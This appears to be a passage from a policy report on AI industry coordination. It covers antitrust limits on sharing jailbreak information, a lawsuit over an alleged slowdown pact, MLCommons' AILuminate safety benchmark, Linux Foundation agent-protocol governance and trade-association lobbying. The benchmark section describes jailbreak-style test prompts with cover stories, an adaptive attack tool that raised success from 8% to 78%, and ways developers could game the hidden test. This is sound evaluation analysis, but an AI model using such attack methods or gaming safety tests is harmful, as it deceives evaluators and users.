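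Officials have done little to clarify the rules. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. They later asked for comments on new guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those urging the agencies to cover AI safety and security. In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, and a jailbreak may spread widely in that time.

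It is hard to tell how much sharing antitrust law prevents. A Just Security article calls fear of antitrust law a central obstacle, relying partly on what employees of leading developers have said off the record about their lawyers' advice. The article, written by people who helped develop the proposal behind a bill on the subject, acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Legal advice is also a convenient excuse for a company that does not want to help a competitor. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The FMF's exchange supports this view at least for jailbreaks and other technical flaws, which members have shared without an exemption.

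### Companies outside the exchange

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not an FMF member, and Just Security notes that no start-ups or smaller companies are either. These gaps in membership weaken any defence against distillation, because someone whom six companies have blocked from copying their models can turn to a seventh with a comparable one. Members may also hear about a dangerous jailbreak long before a small developer whose product has the same flaw.

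A small developer that cannot meet the FMF's membership conditions is also less able to pay lawyers to approve its own information exchanges with competitors. In February the FMF said it would try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". That could include SpaceXAI, but most small firms would have to wait.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Just Security supports, would protect companies of any size. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the bill in July 2026. It would cover six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that poses a significant threat to national security. Companies could share information and assist each other against these risks, and could also agree to delay developing or releasing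 a model. Allowing such delays goes well beyond the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects information sharing and assistance.

Under the bill, a company would bear the burden of proving that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. It would also have to control how its staff used the information and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop the conduct.

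That defence would be hard to apply to distillation, because a company that stands to lose revenue to a Chinese copy of its model rarely fights the copying for security reasons alone. If courts read "exclusive" literally, the protection might fail in the case its supporters emphasise, while a looser reading would do less to stop companies from using security as a cover for commercial aims.

### The dispute over slowing down together

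In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate a slower pace of development. He wrote that the government could help by mediating talks between companies, or at least by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

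Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

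*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and it cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If a court accepted that reasoning, companies would have a good reason not to ask officials for permission.

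The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They draw much the same distinction as the Supreme Court did in *Allied Tube*, between companies persuading the government and competitors making the decision among themselves.

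The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving that there was an agreement, because several executives can publicly support an idea without committing their companies to it. They would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed subscribers. Their best evidence may be that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but this could mean joint safety work without any promise to slow down. Press coverage from September reports no ruling, so the allegations remain untested.

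The press accounts do not connect the alleged agreement with the FMF. The defendants include SpaceXAI, which is not an FMF member, and the subscribers did not sue Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, which are members. The case is therefore not evidence that the FMF's exchange of threat information broke the law.

Amodei's request met with suspicion in Washington. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was describing the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called the request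 "a ruse". Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year, when senators at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The experts were probably members of a standing panel that the Chamber had assembled by 2025, which includes senior enforcers from seven administrations, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt Report* (2025). Because the Chamber chose the panel itself, the responses are informed opinions rather than a representative poll. Still, a business group has no obvious reason to choose experts who oppose exemptions for business.

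Guidance would probably be enough for most of what the FMF exchanges, because sharing a jailbreak already carries little legal risk and the companies' lawyers mainly need reassurance. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A joint slowdown is harder to protect this way. Federal guidance does not bind state officials or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

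## MLCommons and the Linux Foundation: benchmarks and technical protocols

The Frontier Model Forum has six members and mainly publishes advice. MLCommons and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) are much larger, and other organisations use their work directly. MLCommons runs a safety test that grades chatbots, and the AAIF looks after software that connects AI systems to other programs. MLCommons has more than 125 members, according to its *Our Members* page, and the AAIF had 190 by May 2026. Associations this large don't depend on any one member's dues, but a few companies can still have more influence than the rest if they hold board seats, sponsor projects or supply many of the engineers.

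### Who pays for MLCommons

MLCommons began in 2020 as the successor to MLPerf, a group that compared how fast computers could train and run AI models. It is a 501(c)(6) business league, according to ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*, which draws on MLCommons' tax filings. Its revenue rose from $1.4 million in 2020 to $7.8 million in 2024, with more than half of that growth in 2024.

MLCommons now gets more money from sponsors than from members' dues. Its 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, lists $4.43 million in sponsorship and $3.11 million in dues but does not name the sponsors. MLCommons had no employees that year and spent $6.2 million on outside consultants and engineers. Like the FMF, it reported at most $2,000 of lobbying, all in-house. It had a conflict-of-interest policy and reminded people at each official meeting to disclose changes in their interests, but it had no whistleblower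 policy and no independent audit of its accounts.

MLCommons' *Get Involved* page lists the dues that applied before an increase in June 2025. A company with 500 or more employees paid $90,000 a year, plus a $90,000 joining fee. Companies with 10 to 499 employees paid a fifth as much, and companies of both sizes could vote. University faculty could join and vote for free. A government agency or non-profit paid the same as a company of its size but had no vote, even though OMB's circular allows agency staff to vote in standards bodies.

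Five of the nine directors on MLCommons' *Leadership* page in December 2025 worked for Google, Meta, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. The others were a Harvard professor, the head of MLPerf, and people from two smaller technology companies. The same five companies paid for the initial work on AI risk, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page, so they employed a majority of the directors overseeing work they had funded. This does not mean that they bought their seats, since members elect directors, and the directors from Google, Meta and Qualcomm had been on the board since 2020, before the safety work began.

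### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate in 2024, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted material. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) detail the method in *AILuminate*.

The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons such as nerve gas or nuclear bombs. Another five are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. Whether the last two, sexual content and specialised advice, count as hazards depends on the product, since material that is fine in one chatbot may be unacceptable in one meant for children.

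Each category has rules about what a chatbot may say. It may explain in general terms how fraud works, but not help someone commit it. It may write a story in which one bank robber encourages another. Medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong.

Three outside suppliers produced most of the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for official testing, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright. Others imitate someone who knows a little about AI safety and adds a cover story, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official prompts secret so that companies can't train their models to pass.

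Several AI models then assess whether each response breaks the rules. To train some of these evaluators, MLCommons collected several chatbots' responses to practice prompts and had three people label each one by majority vote. In an official test, MLCommons combines the evaluators' results by a method that it also keeps secret, and people can check a sample. It tuned the system to miss as few dangerous responses as possible, so it wrongly flags more harmless ones.

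The chatbot's score is the percentage of its responses that break the rules. Most grades depend on the ratio between this score and that of a reference system. For the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (a measure of size) and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. Suppose the reference score is 1%, or 120 violating responses out of 12,000. The grades would then be:

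| Grade | Rule | Violating responses out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference score | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | 13–60 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference score | 61–179 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference score | 180–359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 360 or more |

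A chatbot with 100 violating responses would be graded Good. If the best small models improved until the reference score was 0.5%, the same chatbot would drop to Fair. This should push companies to keep improving, but a grade of Good shows only that a product is about as safe as a good small model, not whether that is safe enough.

The overall grade also weights all violations equally, so instructions for making nerve gas count the same as a share tip without a disclaimer. A chatbot could give 12 dangerous answers about weapons and still be graded Excellent overall if it had no other violations. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each category, and 12 violations in 1,000 prompts would rule out an Excellent for weapons, but a buyer who looked only at the overall grade would not see that.

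### The tested companies helped write the test

MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its first published results because they were the developers of greatest public interest. All four were founding participants in its AI safety working group, according to Maginative's *MLCommons Forms Working Group to Develop AI Safety Benchmarks*. Employees of Google and Meta helped write the AILuminate paper, and an OpenAI employee appears in its acknowledgements. The working group's three chairs came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology.

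Anyone could join the group for free, and it decided design questions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. This is more open than the FMF's drafting process. But MLCommons held no public comment period, so people without time to take part in the group had little chance to object.

Companies that sponsored the work could choose whether to have their systems included in the first results. Sponsorship did not improve a system's grade, but sponsors could opt in for some good publicity if they expected to do well, or stay out if they expected to do badly. The problem is limited because the four best-known developers were included regardless of sponsorship.

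Developers can help design a benchmark without seeing its prompts. In a press release, MLCommons (2025) said that none of the models it evaluated had been exposed to the prompts in advance or had access to the judging system. Its rules discourage developers from tuning a model to refuse the topics on the hazard list. If a company advertises a grade, the product must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the version that MLCommons tested. A company that breaks the rules can face a public correction or a permanent ban.

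Even under these rules, a company could record the secret prompts, because MLCommons tests some models through their developers' own online services and the prompts pass through the developers' computers. Ghosh and colleagues list this as one way the benchmark could fail. MLCommons has reserve prompts it can rotate into the official set, and it plans to watch for signs that models have learned the test.

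The other weakness is that a model used as a judge might favour its own developer's systems, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. MLCommons considered safety models from Meta, Google and Nvidia as judges. Using several judges makes this bias less likely to affect a grade, but MLCommons does not reveal which models it chose, so outsiders can't check whether a company's model helps to grade that company's chatbot.

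### How much a good grade shows

Each AILuminate test judges a chatbot's response to one prompt, but a real attacker can keep trying. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that adjusted its prompts after each attempt. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an expert attacker would get far more unsafe responses than their benchmark does.

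Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) makes the same criticism, arguing that widely used single-turn benchmarks, including AILuminate, systematically understate the risk from repeated attempts. Cisco sells AI security products and runs its own leaderboard, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with other tests, but AILuminate's developers largely agree with it on this point.

Ghosh and colleagues think errors by the judges are the largest source of uncertainty. A single chatbot's plausible scores can span more than one grade. The same judges score the reference models, which cancels out some of the error, but a buyer should not give much weight to the difference between a chatbot that just reaches Good and one that just misses it.

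While MLCommons was developing an earlier version of the test, its contributors listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. That list grew into *BenchRisk*, the project described in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). Working group participants developed it with the UL Research Institutes, a safety research non-profit, and it now also covers other benchmarks.

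MLCommons completed an early version of its questionnaire for AILuminate and published the answers. They show, for example, that MLCommons did not collect prompts from real users or compare its own prompts with those a working product receives. So a chatbot's 1% failure rate on the test does not mean that 1% of its answers in ordinary use are unsafe. The answers are fairly candid, but they are MLCommons's assessment of its own benchmark. They are credited to "Peter and Kurt", presumably Peter Mattson, the Google engineer who is president of MLCommons, and Kurt Bollacker, one of its engineers.

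MLCommons has responded to some of the criticism by drafting a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which adds attacks to the AILuminate prompts and measures how much less safe a model's responses become. The draft concentrates on open-weight models. Its results don't name them, which MLCommons describes as its policy for benchmarks still in development. Leaving out the names is fair to developers while the method may still change, but buyers can't yet use the results to choose a product.

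### Work with governments

MLCommons wants policymakers to use AILuminate and designed the overall grade partly for people who ask, "Should we permit use of this system?" A government that answered this question about acceptable risk by requiring a grade of Good would tie its safety rule to the performance of two small models. Ghosh and colleagues caution that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

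MLCommons' clearest public-sector partnership is with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that Singapore's government launched in 2023. The foundation helped develop AILuminate and leads the work on a Chinese-language version. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes the partnership's aim as a set of common safety tests for generative AI.

In the United States, MLCommons is linked to government mostly through individual researchers. NASA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory appear on the working group's list of participants. The AILuminate paper has co-authors from NASA, two other national laboratories and the European Commission's AI Office. Their agencies can learn how the test works and suggest changes without committing to use its grades. MLCommons could become more important to governments if companies take up a proposal to fund shared test infrastructure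 through it.

MLCommons also uses the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, a federal law that encourages competitors to do research together. It filed an updated notice under the act in May 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *MLCommons Updates Global Team for Antitrust Collaboration Protection*. In specified circumstances, the notice protects member companies from triple damages over the joint work. The 2004 law on standards bodies does not give member companies this protection.

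### Three projects that companies gave away

The Linux Foundation, best known for supporting the Linux operating system, is also a 501(c)(6) association. On 9 December 2025 it announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which deals with AI agents, systems that can use tools and carry out tasks with some independence. The AAIF is a fund within the Linux Foundation, so it has no tax exemption or public tax return of its own.

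Three companies donated the first projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's founding announcement (2025). Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. Without a shared protocol, connecting five AI applications to 20 tools, such as calendars and databases, would need 100 connectors if every application needed its own connector for each tool. With MCP, each application and each tool would need to support the protocol only once, for a total of 25 implementations.

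OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a standard text file that gives coding agents instructions for a particular project, such as how to run its tests. Block, a payments company, donated goose, an open-source framework for agents that run mainly on the user's own computer. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* describes all three donated projects.

Companies can gain from giving technical protocols away. MCP becomes more useful to Anthropic as more tools support it, and competitors have less reason to avoid a protocol that Anthropic no longer owns.

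### Eight seats at $350,000 each

The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers. Companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation pay between $5,000 and $20,000 more than those that do.

| Tier | Dues | What it gives on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat, for no more than eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate someone for election to a shared seat |
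| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | No seat, but members can nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No seat and no vote |

The founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Five of them also have seats on the FMF's board, counting Amazon Web Services as Amazon. At the listed price, the eight pay a total of $2.8 million, almost as much as the FMF's 2025 revenue. The AAIF marks the tier as unavailable, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed seat.

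These seats carry real power. In April 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page offered Platinum companies influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new technical projects, with "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions". A later version of the page instead promises "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy, but still guarantees a seat. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) appointed David Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, to chair the board.

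The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho criticized the prices on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, writing that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Joshua Cornejo (2025) replied with links to the fees of the consortium and of the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source body, and said that such fees mostly pay administrative staff. Cornejo was right that membership fees are common, but he did not address what members get in return, which is what Carvalho was asking.

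### Who decides what goes into the code

Linux Foundation funds usually separate money from technical decisions. For example, the participation agreement for OpenSearch, a search program with its own fund there, puts the fund's board under one charter and covers technical oversight separately. At the AAIF, the governing board handles strategy and the budget, a Technical Committee advises on technical matters, and each project's maintainers review proposed changes, so a Platinum seat does not let a company rewrite MCP. Companies can contribute to AAIF projects without joining, according to Open Source For You.

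The separation is incomplete because the governing board appointed the Technical Committee. The board also has a say in which new projects the foundation accepts. If two groups offered competing protocols for payments between agents, the Platinum companies could help decide which one got the foundation's name, staff and publicity, even if they had worked on neither.

How each project handles disagreements is also important. After the launch, the Agentic AI Foundation said that formal governance models for MCP, goose and AGENTS.md would define how each project makes changes and accepts contributions. A rule that let maintainers from one company approve their own proposals would matter more to most developers than who sits on the board.

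Companies can also gain influence by supplying labour. A company that pays ten engineers to work on MCP full time will probably shape it more than one with a single part-time volunteer, whatever their membership tiers. This may be good for the protocol, since ten engineers will fix more bugs, but it favours large companies even in a project that is free to join.

### Agent protocols and public agencies

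Public bodies are joining the AAIF as well as using its software. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists Sandia National Laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the U.S. Army among the new Associates, along with the non-profit Consumer Reports. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) presents this as evidence that institutions see open standards as the basis for using agents safely. None of these Associates has a vote. The AAIF makes a more ambitious pitch to companies, telling prospective members that they can help write technical standards and put their views "in front of policymakers".

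NIST and CAISI are working on standards for AI agents, and a protocol that many products already use is an obvious starting point. If an agency wanted rules on how an AI agent proves it has permission to open a file, it could ask MCP's maintainers to add a feature, or it could recommend a secure way to use the existing one. Either would be quicker than creating a government protocol that no product yet supports.

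Whether MCP counts as a voluntary consensus standard would depend on its project rules and on whether people outside the large AI companies have a real part in its decisions. Publishing the protocol openly is not enough. Even if MCP did not qualify, an agency could consider it because it is widely used, provided no suitable consensus standard existed.

### What more money buys

Sponsorship at MLCommons can bring more influence than paying higher dues, which does not increase a member's listed share of the vote. Sponsorship helps determine which projects go ahead, and AILuminate's sponsors also had the option of being included in its first results.

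The AAIF sells influence more openly than MLCommons, and paying more gains a company much more formal power at the AAIF than it does at MLCommons. A Platinum member pays $150,000 more than a Gold member and gets a guaranteed seat, while Gold members can only compete for a shared one. Academics can vote at MLCommons without paying, but a university that joins the AAIF as an Associate gets no vote.

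The AAIF's defenders can reply that this power is limited because anyone can read the specifications and code. If the Platinum companies changed MCP to favour their own products, other developers could see the change and refuse to adopt it, or copy the project (known as forking) and continue without them. Because users can leave, the board has a reason to treat them well.

This is a good reply, but forking is easier for some than for others. Amazon started OpenSearch in 2021 as a fork of the search program Elasticsearch, after the company behind Elasticsearch adopted a more restrictive licence. Amazon had the engineers to maintain it and plenty of customers to use it. A start-up with the same legal right would have been far less likely to succeed. A protocol like MCP is even harder to replace than a search program. It is useful mainly because so many tools support it, and a fork would begin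 with few or none of them.

For AILuminate, the right to copy offers much less protection. People can reuse the hazard definitions, the public prompts and ModelBench, the open-source software that runs the test, but they can't repeat the official test without the hidden prompts and the judges. A company that thinks its model should have been graded Good instead of Fair can't point to the responses the judges got wrong, and a rival that suspects the judges favour a sponsor's model can't check whether they do. Someone could write a new benchmark, but its results would not show whether MLCommons' grades were right.

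MLCommons could let a few outsiders see the secret parts of its benchmark. If it published everything, developers could train their models to pass. A government laboratory or a university team with no money from the sponsors could have people grade a sample of the models' responses to the hidden test, and publish how often the benchmark's judges were wrong about each developer's models. MLCommons already has prompts in reserve, so it could replace any that leaked.

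## Trade associations that lobby for AI companies

The FMF says it does not lobby, and MLCommons reports almost no lobbying. Frontier AI developers can lobby Congress in their own names or pay a trade association that lobbies openly. These associations are also 501(c)(6) business leagues, and they have far more money than the FMF. They comment on technical work at NIST and CAISI too, so officials may hear from the same company through several organisations.

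### Budgets and members

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 member companies, from chipmakers to frontier developers. Mike Flynn, a senior vice-president of ITI, named Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*).

TechNet describes itself as a network of technology chief executives and senior executives. It has announced Anthropic and OpenAI as members. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, and David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief legal officer, have sat on its Executive Council.

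The US Chamber of Commerce represents companies in every industry and has surveyed antitrust experts about AI. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), also known as the App Association, says it represents small and medium-sized software developers.

| Association | Revenue | Largest category of income on its tax return |
|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | $225.8 million (2024) | Contributions, 92.8% (2023) |
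| ITI | $22.2 million (year to November 2024) | Payments for services, 92.9% |
| TechNet | $15.8 million (2024) | Payments for services, 97.8% (2023) |
| ACT | $15.5 million (2024) | Contributions, 96.0% |

ITI paid its president $1.34 million (ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*), more than the FMF's total spending in the year to June 2024. TechNet has grown fastest in recent years. Its revenue was $4.3 million in 2020 (ProPublica's *Technology Network*) and had more than tripled by 2024, the latest year in Association Insight's *TechNet*. The Chamber took in $196.5 million in 2023 (ProPublica's *Chamber Of Commerce Of The United States Of America*) and about $29 million more in 2024 (Impala's *Chamber of Commerce of the USA*), but it works on so many subjects that its budget is a poor measure of its work on AI.

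Revenue is also a poor measure of lobbying for the smaller associations, because they spend money on other things. ITI, for example, hosts INCITS, a committee that develops American standards for information technology, and ITI's returns through 2023 list an executive in charge of it. INCITS has its own procedures, and hosting it does not let ITI's lobbyists write its standards. But an agency that sends staff to an INCITS meeting is dealing with ITI, which also lobbies Congress for some of the companies at the meeting.

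Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council* shows $17.3 million in membership dues. That averages about $216,000 for each of 80 companies. Dues probably vary with company size, but ITI depends much less on any single member than the FMF does.

### Similar advice from different associations

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents (NIST, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments in response. TechNet, ACT and the FMF each submitted comments dated 9 March. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade association, also responded.

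TechNet (2026) asked CAISI for "risk-based, performance-defining guidelines rather than prescriptive mandates". CCIA (2026) similarly wanted the government to define safety outcomes and let companies decide how to achieve them. Under this approach, CAISI might say that an agent must never use a tool without permission, and leave each developer to design the controls.

This advice is sensible because the technology changes every few months, and a rule requiring one particular safeguard could soon be useless. But officials need a reliable test to tell whether a company has achieved an outcome. TechNet calls evaluation one of the most underdeveloped areas of agent security, and CCIA says current methods "are in their infancy". Until better tests exist, a company could claim to have met CAISI's goals and nobody could disprove it.

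Both associations cite aviation in support of their case, because regulators there have moved from uniform restrictions to performance-based rules. Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft that performs badly. CAISI has no comparable power over AI agents, and neither association asked for it to be given one.

The two comments also both recommend combining "deterministic" controls, such as fixed limits on what an agent can access, with "reasoning-based" defences that adapt to an attack. Both praise the same testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute and the same principles from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Both call for a national privacy law and suggest that the government buy from a wider range of vendors, which would help companies trying to win government business from current suppliers.

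The associations may have worked from a common draft, heard the same points from a shared member, or read the same literature. In each case, the comments should not count as two independent opinions.

Some of the recommendations also draw on Google's work, which may well be a good starting point. But TechNet asked CAISI to use the "Secure AI Framework" as a basis for guidance on agents without mentioning that Google created it, so a reader who did not already know the framework would take it for a product of the industry as a whole. TechNet and CCIA both pointed to Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in April 2025. CCIA's footnotes credit the protocol to Google.

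TechNet also used a consultation about security to make a commercial request. It argued, reasonably, that agents need a reliable way to identify themselves, so that an organisation can find out who deployed an agent and what it is allowed to do. It then asked for protections against "default blocking" and against intermediaries that charge agents for access. Companies that sell agents would benefit if websites could not easily block them, but a publisher or shop might want to block agents, and blocking unknown agents by default can also be good security.

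The associations sometimes ask the government to do more. According to Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks*, ITI wanted NIST to add more to a draft cybersecurity guide about AI systems that monitor and control critical infrastructure, including how such systems should fail safely. In June, Flynn asked Congress to establish CAISI in law and increase its funding. More funding would help the public if CAISI used it to test models, but the request also gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with ITI.

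By late May 2026 NIST had published its summary of the comments on AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters wanted the government to give guidance on implementation, help people share information and promote standards. Many commenters besides TechNet had asked for guidance and standards, so the summary is not evidence that TechNet influenced NIST. CAISI could also easily grant TechNet's request to avoid mandates, because it cannot issue them.

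### Who pays the Association for Competitive Technology?

ACT | The App Association (2026) told CAISI that the small businesses it represents often develop new technical approaches but face "persistent structural barriers". Officials have good reason to listen to groups like this, because OMB expects them to consider small firms, and few of those firms can follow a technical consultation themselves.

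Small firms may not be ACT's main funders either. In September 2022 Bloomberg reported that the vast majority of ACT's funding came from Apple, which was not a member. ACT acknowledged that Apple provided more than half but said it was not beholden to the company. Former employees told Bloomberg that the share was much higher and that Apple had a dominant role in shaping ACT's positions.

ACT's tax returns cannot settle this disagreement. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology* shows that contributions made up $14.9 million of ACT's $15.5 million in revenue in 2024. Those contributions could have come from about 3,000 developers giving $5,000 each, or from one very large company and a few smaller donors. The full return can show whether one payment is much larger than the others, but not who made it.

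The 96% figure depends on how the association classifies its income and doesn't show how many companies provide it, so it isn't evidence of dependence on one donor. The Chamber also lists more than 90% of its income as contributions, while ITI lists none because it reports its members' dues as payments for services.

The returns are more useful for showing change over time. ACT's revenue rose from $3.2 million in 2017 to $15.5 million in 2024, while developers and regulators were challenging Apple's control over its App Store. That timing fits Bloomberg's account, but it would also fit a successful recruitment drive among small developers. Some of the figures also need checking. The 2024 return lists negative liabilities of $2.6 million, which makes ACT's net assets larger than its total assets.

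Outsiders can sometimes identify a donor that is another non-profit, because non-profits report the grants they make on their own public returns. For example, Impala's *Technology Network* lists $994,600 that TechNet received from BSA, a trade association for business software companies, or about 6% of TechNet's 2024 revenue. A company that pays BSA may therefore have helped to fund TechNet without joining it. Apple, as a for-profit company, files no public return of this kind.

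Even if Apple still pays for most of ACT's work, ACT may give good advice on agent security, where Apple and small developers could easily want the same thing. The risk that its advice will favor Apple is greater on questions that divide them, such as what an app store may charge. An agency could reduce this risk by asking any association that claims to represent small firms how many of them pay dues, what share of its income they provide and how they approved its comment. Federal appeals courts already require similar disclosures from groups that file friend-of-the-court briefs, which must state whether a party to the case helped write or pay for the brief.

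### Anthropic leaves ITI over chip exports

In early September 2026 ITI wrote to the Armed Services Committees of both houses of Congress, asking them to remove three bills on AI technology exports from a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three bills and ended its ITI membership in protest, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to make smuggling harder. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving exports of sensitive chips to hostile countries, and would allow time for a review. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI argued that the bills would damage American companies' position in world markets.

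Flynn had already criticised the Chip Security Act in his June testimony. He argued that a tracking requirement would make foreign customers think the US government controlled American technology, at a time when the European Union was worried about a "kill switch". He also objected to Congress fixing export rules in law for years, when the Commerce Department could adjust them as technology changed. Both arguments are serious, but the second is more convincing if the department uses its discretion well. Supporters of the bills wanted controls that a future administration could not easily drop.

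Both sides also had money at stake. Flynn cited an estimate that the American semiconductor industry made about three-quarters of its 2023 sales to foreign customers, and ITI's members include the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers that would benefit from better ones. Its support for the bills may be sincere, but the bills would probably also help its business.

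Anthropic appears to have been paying dues to ITI while ITI argued against a bill that Anthropic wanted. In the same June testimony, Flynn pointed to cybersecurity programmes that ITI's members had launched, and his footnote cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic lost some influence inside ITI by leaving in September, but its departure showed Congress that at least one frontier developer disagreed with the association.

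ITI had not succeeded by the time Anthropic left. The three bills had substantial support from both parties in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the White House had given technical help with the text, and conservative groups such as Heritage Action backed them. The defence bill was still awaiting a vote in the full Senate.

### Overriding state laws

The associations' positions on state regulation have been closer to those of their largest members. TechNet's *Get the Facts* argues for a single federal framework with "carefully crafted preemption provisions", which would override state AI laws. When President Trump signed an executive order against such laws in December 2025, TechNet welcomed it and noted that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

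That number overstates the burden on companies, because most bills never become law. By August 2025, five states had passed significant AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Companies have a legitimate complaint if those laws conflict, and a small developer will find it harder than Google to follow several sets of rules. But a federal law that overrode the states without setting comparable requirements would remove protections along with the conflicts.

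OpenAI, Meta and Google were also lobbying the White House and Congress directly, so they were not using trade associations to hide their views. But an association can make a few companies' position look like the view of a whole sector. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon, Apple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, framed its opposition to state rules in terms of economic growth, urging lawmakers to invite innovation into their states.

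Even after the executive order, the associations needed Congress to pass the national framework, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

### Members of both kinds of association

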